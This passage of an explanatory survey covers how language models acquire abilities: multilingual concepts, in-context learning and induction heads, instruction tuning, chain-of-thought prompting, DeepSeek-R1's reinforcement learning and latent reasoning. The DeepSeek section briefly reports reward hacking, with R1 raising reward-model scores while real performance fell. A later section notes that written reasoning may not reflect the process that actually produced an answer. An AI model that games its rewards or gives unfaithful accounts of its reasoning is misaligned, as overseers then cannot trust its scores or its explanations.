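A model's concepts also depend on which languages it learns. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models also trained on a second language, matching either the amount of English or the total amount of training. In 32 comparisons, adding a second language changed the model's representations of English concepts more than repeating the English-only training did. On average, the changes were largest in the middle layers, where sharing between languages is also greatest. Two second languages could shift the same English concept towards opposite ends of a contrast in meaning.

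*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) links the language a model reasons in to how varied its answers are. In the experiments, reasoning models were made to use another language by starting their reasoning with a translated phrase. Different answers in different languages don't always show that a model fails to share concepts between them, because translation may change the question. For example, the Spanish "mañana" can mean "morning" or "tomorrow", so a question that contains it may be ambiguous only in Spanish.

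### Separable from a language but learned from language

The middle layers of these models seem to use concepts that are separable from any one language, though biased towards English. This counts against the claim that a model reasons in a particular language, such as English or French. A weaker claim could still be true, that a model reasons in a code closely tied to words in general, and Gurnee's results fit that quite well.

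None of this shows that a model could have acquired the concepts without language, since all these models learned them mainly from text. They don't seem to need translations to align their languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that an early multilingual version of BERT could apply what it learned for a task in one language to others without training on matched translations. This is presumably because people write about much the same things in every language, so similar patterns recur. *Double Trouble* suggests that the vocabulary still influences the result, as Lupyan and colleagues would expect if a language's words teach a learner which distinctions to make.

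Shared concepts could also explain why further training in one language often carries over to others. Dumas and colleagues cite work in which developers trained models to follow instructions, or to avoid harmful replies, using only English examples, and the models' behaviour changed in other languages too. In such cases the training improves the same ability in many languages, whereas an unlock would have to improve many different abilities.

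## GPT-3 and InstructGPT: learning from examples and following instructions

Two changes in the early 2020s may have unlocked more general abilities in language models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn many tasks it hadn't been trained on from a few examples in its prompt. In 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so users often needed no examples.

### Worked examples in a prompt

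Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. People can often manage with a short instruction or an example or two. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether a much larger model could do the same. In one task, a program put a random symbol or space between the letters of a word, and the model had to recover the word. A short prompt for it might look like this:

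> g!a.r/d e!n = garden
>
> w.i/n!d o.w = window
>
> s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =

GPT-3 continues text, and "succession" is the continuation that fits the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so nothing it picks up from one prompt carries over to the next.

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100.

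| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring rotated words, such as "lyinevitab" | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Reading words spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples made only a small difference to trivia, which depends mostly on facts from pretraining. They helped much more with the first two letter puzzles. Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-3 learned these puzzles from the prompt, since it could hardly do them from an instruction and they were probably not in its training text. But a base model may also fail because it doesn't treat an instruction as a request, in which case the examples partly clarify the task rather than teach the model how to do it. Brown and colleagues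 leave open how far models learn new tasks from a prompt or recognise tasks from training.

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million weights. The second largest model, with 13 billion, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and got fewer than 10% of harder sums right. GPT-3, with 175 billion, got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. It can't have memorised many of the answers, because a search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. It also made mistakes typical of someone calculating, such as failing to carry a 1.

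Arithmetic may have improved gradually with size, even though the scores appear to jump, because GPT-3 had more than 13 times as many weights as the next-largest model and nobody tested the sizes in between. Most other scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models tended to gain more from examples. Even GPT-3 did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another.

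### How a model continues a pattern

A network with fixed weights needs some mechanism for using the earlier text in its context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that induction heads may account for most of this ability. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

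For example, the name "Dursleys" appears several times at the start of *Harry Potter*, and a model reads it as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The first time, a head in an early layer adds to "leys" the information that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to locate the earlier "leys" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

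The rule is the same for any pair of tokens, so it works even on random sequences that never appeared in training. It can also cause wrong predictions. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, the model predicts "Dursley" again after the "Mrs" in "Mrs Potter".

The prompt with the inserted symbols repeats no words, so exact copying isn't enough. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads can also match merely similar items, and they report that some heads that copy text also do more abstract matching.

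To see when models develop in-context learning, the researchers compared the penalty for predicting the 50th token of a text with the penalty for predicting the 500th. A model that uses the earlier text well should have a lower penalty at the 500th token. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to around 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

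Induction heads formed in the same period, which covers perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training. The change produced a visible bump in the graph of the average penalty. BabyLM models are trained on too little text to reach this stage.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning, since the two could appear together without one causing the other. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, and single-layer models never developed much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that each head could use a blend of a token and the one before it, single-layer models developed the ability, and larger models developed it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

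The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 training snapshots of each. They suggest that models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms for using a prompt.

Even if induction heads are essential, they don't explain GPT-3's results. The 0.4 difference was nearly the same in small and large models and didn't change for the rest of training, whereas the ability to do arithmetic from examples depended heavily on size. Brown's smaller models had presumably formed induction heads too, but they couldn't add three-digit numbers. Induction heads may let a model use the examples, but what it can do with them depends on skills it acquires more gradually.

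### Language or its statistics

In-context learning may not need language. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) trained networks on images instead of text and varied the statistics of the training data. Networks learned from examples in their input when the data, like text, had many rare items and was bursty, meaning that items came in clusters. The word "otter", for example, may appear twenty times in one article and not at all in the next thousand. In-context learning was also stronger when an item's meaning changed with its context, as the meaning of "she" does.

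Under these conditions, a network gains little from storing a rare item, but using recent input helps immediately if the item has just appeared and is likely to appear again. In Chan's first experiments, networks learned from context or stored information in their weights, but couldn't do both. GPT-3 can do both, since it recalls facts to answer trivia questions and uses examples to solve letter puzzles.

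The network's design also mattered. In-context learning appeared in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, but not in recurrent networks, an older type. Transformers use attention heads to look back at earlier input, while recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary.

Chan and colleagues point out that many other kinds of natural data have the same statistics. Their result is good evidence that in-context learning depends on the pattern of the data and the design of the network, not on language itself. This fits the earlier finding that training on meaningless brackets helps a network learn Spanish. But picking up a new category from a few examples is much simpler than solving analogies or adding numbers. Language may contribute less to a model's ability to use examples than to the knowledge it can apply to them.

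### Working out a logical rule

Finding the rule behind a set of examples is a basic part of reasoning. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people on a task in which an invented word such as "wudsy" applies to some objects and not others. The objects differ in size, colour and shape. The learner labels a set of one to five objects, sees the correct labels, and moves on to the next set, for 25 sets in all. People saw pictures, while the models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" with all the earlier labels in the prompt.

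In 34 of the 112 rules, the label depended only on the object itself, for instance whether it was blue or small but not both. The other 78 also involved the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The figures below are for the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has had time to find the rule.

| Learner | Rules about the object itself | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
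| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights, base model | 97% | 78% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights, base model | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights, chat model | 83% | 67% |
| Largest GPT-2 | 72% | 67% |

GPT-2's prompt could hold only 14 sets, but people scored 90% and 75% after seeing that many. Across all 112 rules, the base version of Gemma did about as well as people, although nobody had built logic into it or tuned it to follow instructions.

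The scores don't show that models found the same rules as people. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, the rule agreed with at least 95% of its labels, so it seems to have described what it was doing. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the rules about the object itself and none of the rules about the whole set. When the true rule was "the only blue object", for example, GPT-4 gave "small blue rectangle or triangle". It was listing features of the objects that had fitted the rule so far, which often gives the right label without capturing the rule itself.

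People may do something similar, since earlier researchers couldn't get them to state their rules precisely. To compare the course of learning, Loo and colleagues trained about 2% of Gemma's weights on people's answers. The tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the best previous models of the task, which had "and", "or" and "not" built in. When they tuned Gemma on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules well isn't enough to match people's answers.

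The tuning also helped with 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of training, probably because these shared parts with the training rules. It made almost no difference to rules about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the training rules used. Loo and colleagues therefore think tuning mostly made Gemma rely more on concepts it already had.

These results support the claim that learning from text can produce some general reasoning, because the task isn't about any particular subject and the base models did well on much of it. They don't show that sentence structure is responsible, because people use "and", "or" and "not" constantly in writing, and a model could have learned these concepts from the content of its training text.

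### Judging in-context learning as an unlock

In-context learning works on many kinds of tasks. With the same weights, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia, solve analogies and do sums, tasks that had each previously required separate training. It could also use a new word after reading its definition. When Brown and colleagues defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about playing one that an uncle had given as a gift.

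GPT-2 could already learn from examples, though only weakly. Brown and colleagues mainly made the model larger and trained it for longer on more varied text. Across 42 tests, average scores rose steadily with model size when the model had only an instruction, and faster when it had examples. The one abrupt event, the formation of induction heads, happens early in training, even in small models that remain poor at most tasks. It may be necessary for learning from examples, but many abilities don't improve sharply when it happens.

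### Three stages of training

GPT-3 was awkward to use because the user had to write a prompt whose natural continuation was the desired answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which responds to plain requests.

The first stage was instruction tuning on responses that people had written. Next, people compared different outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

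A reward model gives each output a score, r. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first output:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 3 and 1 mean an 88% predicted probability that people prefer the first output. If people preferred the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Once the reward model predicts people's choices fairly well, it can rate far more outputs than people have time to read.

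Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The InstructGPT models had the same design as GPT-3 and differed only in their further training. They also followed explicit constraints in a request more reliably.

People were judging whether a response was what they wanted, so their preference for the small model doesn't show that it knew more or reasoned better. A modest model that attempts the task will often beat a stronger one that continues the request with another request. The result shows that a model's usefulness can change a lot without a matching change in its knowledge, and that its size is a poor guide to how capable it will seem to users.

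### How much the base model could already do

If tuning mostly helps people reach abilities that a base model already has, very limited tuning should be enough. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with response tuning, which trains a model on responses without their instructions. A model might train on a recipe for tiramisu without seeing the request for it. Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to estimate p(y | x), the probability of a response y given an instruction x. Response tuning teaches only p(y), or which responses are good in general.

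Models tuned in this way still followed instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports the same result with a similar method, which trained models on text made up of a marker for the assistant's turn and a response. The models responded appropriately when the researchers later gave them instructions in the normal format.

This is strong evidence that pretraining had already taught the models how requests relate to responses. The tuning text contained no requests, so it couldn't have taught this directly. Ordinary writing is full of questions followed by answers and titles followed by recipes, so a base model has many chances to learn the connection. Tuning then makes the model treat its prompt as a request more consistently.

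Two things may limit what these experiments show. A good response often reveals the request, for example when a recipe starts with the name of the dish, so the responses may still have contained some information about the requests. By 2024, web text could also include conversations with chatbots, so the base models may have learned more about following instructions than GPT-3 did.

Tuning can also make an ability harder to elicit. On Loo's logical rules, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 9 percentage points lower than the base version of the same size on rules about the object itself, and 7 points lower on the others. Part of the gap may be due to the prompts, which were formatted differently for chat and base models. But there is no sign that training for conversation improved Llama 2's grasp of logic.

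### Languages that exist only as instructions

A model may need little understanding to follow an instruction if the right response resembles something in its training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by describing invented languages in words, without giving examples. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that only recombines familiar patterns of words. A good answer in these languages looks bizarre by the standards of ordinary text, so a stochastic parrot should fail to produce one.

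They tested four models, 50 times on each task. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 had been tuned to follow instructions, while the version of Llama 3 they used was a base model. Qwen3 did the tasks both with and without writing out its reasoning first. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, but the aim was to find out whether anything of this kind is possible.

In the first set of tasks, each model had to write a story in a language made of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". To check whether the models were just repeating the pairs they had read, Zimmerman and colleagues also gave each one a prompt that listed the same pairs but asked for a story in English. The rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the new language, compared with 0.2% in its typical English story. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 showed a similar contrast. The prompts differed in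 other ways too, but reading the pairs wasn't enough to make these models use them. Llama 3 hardly used the pairs in either case.

In the second set, the model had to add an irrelevant verb after every main verb and mark the added verb with the ending "-qw". Nearby verbs in normal text usually have related meanings, and the models often added a verb close in meaning to the first. When the instruction also said that the two verbs should be unrelated, the pairs became less similar in every model, including Llama 3. No particular word in the prompt would produce this relationship between meanings, so the models were responding to the instruction's description of it.

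The last set involved translating between two invented systems with about 15 rules. In the first system, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying an ending would change the tense. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings of characters did. This is a low standard, because a model could meet it by copying pieces of the prompt.

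A harder version prevented such copying by requiring an answer in numerals and punctuation that didn't appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored zero. Qwen3 sometimes got the whole translation right, which is hard to explain as repeating a familiar sequence of words.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can follow what an instruction says even when it conflicts with familiar patterns, though those patterns still limit their performance. The successes refute the claim that models rely only on which words usually occur together, but don't show that models can go beyond this reliably. The failures on the numerals suggest that a model may know how to mark tense or possession but have trouble doing it with unfamiliar symbols.

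The base model, Llama 3, was the weakest of the four, but its lack of instruction tuning may not be the reason, because the models also differ in size, maker and training text. OLMo 2 failed the hardest task despite being tuned, and Llama 3's partial success with the verbs suggests that some of the ability was there before tuning. Zimmerman and colleagues speculate that later training helps a model prioritize the meaning of a prompt when it conflicts with what usually comes next.

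### Judging instruction tuning as an unlock

Instruction tuning takes much less training than pretraining, but it affects nearly everything people ask a model to do. The improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT would have seemed broad and sudden to a user. It depended on people's demonstrations and judgements, but even more on what the base model had learned from text.

Whether this counts as an unlock depends on how we measure ability. GPT-3 removed the inserted symbols from 8% of words with only an instruction and from 67% with examples. A tuned version that understood the instruction could rise from 8% to 67% without getting any better at manipulating letters. Tuning would seem to improve many abilities at once if we tested models with plain requests. Much of that improvement would disappear if we gave each model the prompt that suits it best, and the rest would better measure what tuning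 had taught it.

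## Chain of thought and reasoning models

The examples in GPT-3's prompts paired each question with a finished answer. If the examples also show the working, a large enough model writes out its own working before it answers, and can then solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Of the possible ways to unlock a model's abilities, this one looks the most like thinking in words. Companies later trained models to write much longer chains, and the resulting reasoning models made large gains in mathematics and programming.

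### One problem, with and without steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

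Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests, without changing any model's weights. The scores below are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PaLM and LaMDA are language models from Google.

| Model | Weights | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
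| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which made their answers slightly worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that the benefit emerges at around 100 billion weights. But chain of thought already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion, and they tested only three sizes of PaLM, so the benefit may have grown gradually. Factors other than size also matter, since LaMDA gained much less than the 62-billion-weight PaLM despite having twice as many weights.

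Writing out reasoning steps helps a model only if it gets most of them right. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted the wire's length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. On problems that needed only one operation, the largest PaLM scored 94% with or without steps. On problems that needed several, steps raised its score from 42% to 95%.

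To find out why the steps helped, Wei and colleagues tested alternatives. LaMDA scored 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens to process but no content. It scored 6.1% when it answered first and explained afterwards, so being reminded of relevant knowledge wasn't enough.

Writing only an equation didn't help on GSM8K either, and LaMDA scored 5.4% that way. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. The sum happens to equal 9, the right answer, but LaMDA's answer was 6. When it wrote full sentences, it correctly calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. Equations did help on simpler problems, where they are easier to read off from the question, but less than full sentences did.

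### Why written steps add power

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 80 in the largest Llama 2, however hard the next token is to work out. If it has to answer immediately, it can't do more dependent calculations in sequence than those layers allow. If it first writes an intermediate result, such as "3", that token stores the result and goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step, such as adding 6.

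Suppose five cups stand in a row with a coin under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then those in 5 and 1, then those in 1 and 3. The coin moves to position 5, then 1, then 3. A model that writes down the coin's position after each swap only has to apply the next swap to the last position it wrote. Without writing anything down, a model could combine several swaps at once, but computer scientists think no fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrarily long lists of swaps.

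A similar-looking problem can be much easier. Wei and colleagues asked models whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others hadn't. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a model can count them all at once. The largest PaLM model could solve this problem without written steps.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers that answer immediately within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the number of written steps determines how much more a transformer can do. If the number of steps may grow as a power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve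 in a number of operations that grows in the same way. Most computer scientists believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that writing out steps lets a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems got longer. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

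The proofs typically treat the written tokens as memory. Each token records part of the simulated machine's state, and later steps read it. The tokens could be arbitrary symbols, so the theory explains why writing tokens helps but gives no special role to natural languages such as English or Chinese. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

The dots didn't help LaMDA because they couldn't serve as memory. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which such filler helped with problems that split into many parallel parts, but didn't extend what a model can compute the way written steps do.

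Writing out steps can also help where the theory doesn't require it. Joining the last letters of "Amy" and "Brown" takes two independent lookups, yet the largest PaLM model solved such problems only 8% of the time without steps and 99% of the time with them. The model probably had enough layers but had never learned to do both lookups and join the results in one go.

### Mostly mathematics and logic

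In published tests, writing out steps has improved models' answers mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. If it made models better at thinking in general, it should improve their answers on most subjects. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without steps, giving 1,218 comparisons. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

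They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. Reasoning in steps made little or no difference to reading comprehension or to common-sense questions, such as where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

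Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had a model turn each problem into equations or logical formulas, then either answer immediately, work through the formulas in writing, or pass them to a conventional program. Writing out the steps mainly helped the model carry out the plan, and the conventional program did this better. Older software could therefore already provide much of the benefit of written steps in 2024, once a language model had interpreted the question.

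Among the exceptions was a test by Wei and colleagues of whether models could judge if sentences about sport were plausible, for instance whether a soccer player would catch a pass in American football. Writing out steps raised the largest PaLM's score from 81% to 95%. But these averages come from models that wrote fairly short chains in response to a prompt, so they don't show what happens when a model is trained extensively to write longer ones.

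### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, had that practice. OpenAI disclosed little about o1's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion weights, using reinforcement learning alone and showing it no worked solutions. In the prompt, DeepSeek told R1-Zero only to reason first and then answer.

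In each round of training, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions whose answers software could check. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for a programming task it ran the code on a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.

The software then compared each response with the others to the same question. If r is a response's reward, its advantage A is

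A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. Ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in the rest less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so training can't favor any of them over the others.

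The reward depends on the final answer, not the reasoning that leads to it. An unusual chain of thought that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a textbook proof, so the model can find methods that people wouldn't have shown it.

Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, then suddenly became frequent after round 8,000. One response interrupts a solution with the phrase "aha moment" and then goes back over the algebra.

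R1-Zero's improvement was sudden partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at round 8,200 of training. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. Many responses had presumably been cut off by the old limit.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what the base model can already do, because a model that never reaches a right answer never gets a reward for one. R1-Zero's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that this base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. A higher average score doesn't show whether R1-Zero learned to solve new kinds of problems or became more reliable at solving those it could sometimes solve before.

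### How far the gains spread

DeepSeek gave its final model, R1, further training to make its output readable and helpful. People and an earlier model rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational, first-person style, which R1 learned to imitate. DeepSeek warns that this style reflects its design choices, not human-like intelligence.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 had much less training in reasoning. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model that OpenAI released before o1. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports, which don't cover every test.

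| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 9% | 79% | 39% | 78% | 80% |
| Codeforces, share of human contestants beaten | 24% | 97% | 59% | 80% | 96% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 50% | 76% | 59% | 76% | 72% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 87% | 92% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| FRAMES, questions about long documents | 81% | – | 73% | 82% | 83% |
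| AlpacaEval, open-ended requests | 51% | – | 70% | 25% | 88% |

The biggest gains were in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The improvement in science was also large, but DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The improvement on questions about long documents is better evidence that the gains spread, because DeepSeek lists no questions of that kind in its reasoning training data.

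R1-Zero's low score on open-ended requests isn't a fair measure of how well it reasons. The judge, a version of GPT-4, was given only the text after the reasoning, which tended to be just a bare answer. The stages between R1-Zero and R1 make a better comparison. One stage gave more reasoning training to a model that had already learned the conversational style. This raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%, but its AlpacaEval score only from 50% to 56%, and it did slightly worse on a similar test. The last stage added rewards for responses that people would like, which raised the AlpacaEval score from 62% to 88% and barely changed the AIME score.

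The method is hard to extend to tasks such as writing because no program can reliably check an essay. DeepSeek used a reward model, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, but found that R1 could learn to get higher scores from the reward model without getting better. In one run, the rewards kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness was hard to determine.

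By 2026, reasoning models could learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which is further evidence that the gains extend to new tasks. But developers can train models on similar games, because a program can be used to check whether a game has been won. Claude Opus 5's uneven results on a private set of games suggest that such training doesn't always improve performance on other games.

### Reasoning in states instead of words

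When a model writes a step, it uses its final state to choose a token, and only that token goes back in at the first layer. Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, skips choosing a token and feeds the final state itself back in as the next input. This state, called a continuous thought, doesn't have to correspond to any word.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to do this gradually. They started with problems that had ordinary written steps, then replaced the first step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the second, and so on. They compared several versions on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles built from statements about invented categories, such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus". The solver has to find a chain of statements that connects a named individual with the right category, among many that lead nowhere.

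| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Continuous thoughts, without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with no thoughts in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by arguing that a continuous thought can keep several possibilities open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. On one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability after the first thought, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which was on a different branch. On the same puzzle, the version with written steps reached a dead end and then produced a link that wasn't in the puzzle.

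The last row of the table weakens this explanation. A model trained on written steps that were later removed scored 95.5% on ProsQA without continuous thoughts, so nearly all the improvement came from the training. Hao and colleagues accept that a lack of computation may not have limited models on these puzzles. GSM8K is better evidence that continuous thoughts help, because removing them lowered the score from 34.1% to 21.6%, though models that wrote out their steps scored higher still.

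Coconut isn't independent of language either. GPT-2 had learned from text, and continuous thoughts didn't help unless the model also learned from written reasoning steps. When Hao and colleagues translated a continuous thought back into tokens, the tokens often matched an intermediate number in the calculation.

Later methods also depend on words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a model's internal states to match those of a teacher that writes out its steps. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares several methods, including SoftThinking, in which the model's next input is a blend of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The Tiny Recursive Model, which learned to solve ARC puzzles without text, is a clearer case of step-by-step computation without language, though a very narrow one.

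R1-Zero's chains were made of words but occasionally mixed English and Chinese, probably because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. To prevent this in R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics performance about the same and made programming slightly worse. A chain therefore doesn't have to be proper prose in one language, and requiring it to be may slightly reduce accuracy.

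### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought can help a model without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Hao and colleagues cite studies in which models seem to have used a different internal process from the one they wrote down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can infer that an animal that spins webs is a spider and has eight legs without writing anything. A model can therefore do some steps internally and write others.

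In a problem from Wei's study, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming, another third go to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA wrote that 12 had gone swimming and 12 had gone to eat, and then that the answer was 12. The answer is right, but LaMDA never wrote out the subtraction of 24 from 36. Wei and colleagues attributed the correct answer to chance, and LaMDA may have just repeated the last number. It may also have done the subtraction internally, and we can't tell which from the text.

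Whether the written steps help a model reach its answer seems to depend partly on the difficulty of the problem. PaLM scored the same with and without steps on problems with one operation, so the steps there may contribute little. But when a model fails without steps and succeeds with them, the steps must contribute something. LaMDA's low score when it explained its answers afterwards supports this. So does a check by Wei and colleagues of 50 of its correct answers on GSM8K, which found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. They point out that sound reasoning is less likely behind correct answers to multiple-choice questions, where a model can more easily be right for the wrong reasons.

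Reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage a model to describe its reasoning accurately. R1-Zero's reward depended on its final answer and format, so a misleading step that helped it reach the right answer didn't lower its reward.

### Words, extra computation or checked answers

The theoretical results and the experiments with dots suggest that written steps help mainly because they let a model reuse its own results. This explains why the gains in 2024 were mostly in mathematics and logic, where a solution often depends on keeping exact intermediate results. Language isn't essential for this, since continuous thoughts gave GPT-2 part of the same benefit.

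Language seems to make step-by-step reasoning much easier to learn. People have written out many worked solutions, so a pretrained model can already continue them, and eight examples are enough to prompt it to write its own. LaMDA's trouble with bare equations suggests that sentences also help a model interpret a problem before calculating. Models had to learn the most effective continuous thoughts from written steps.

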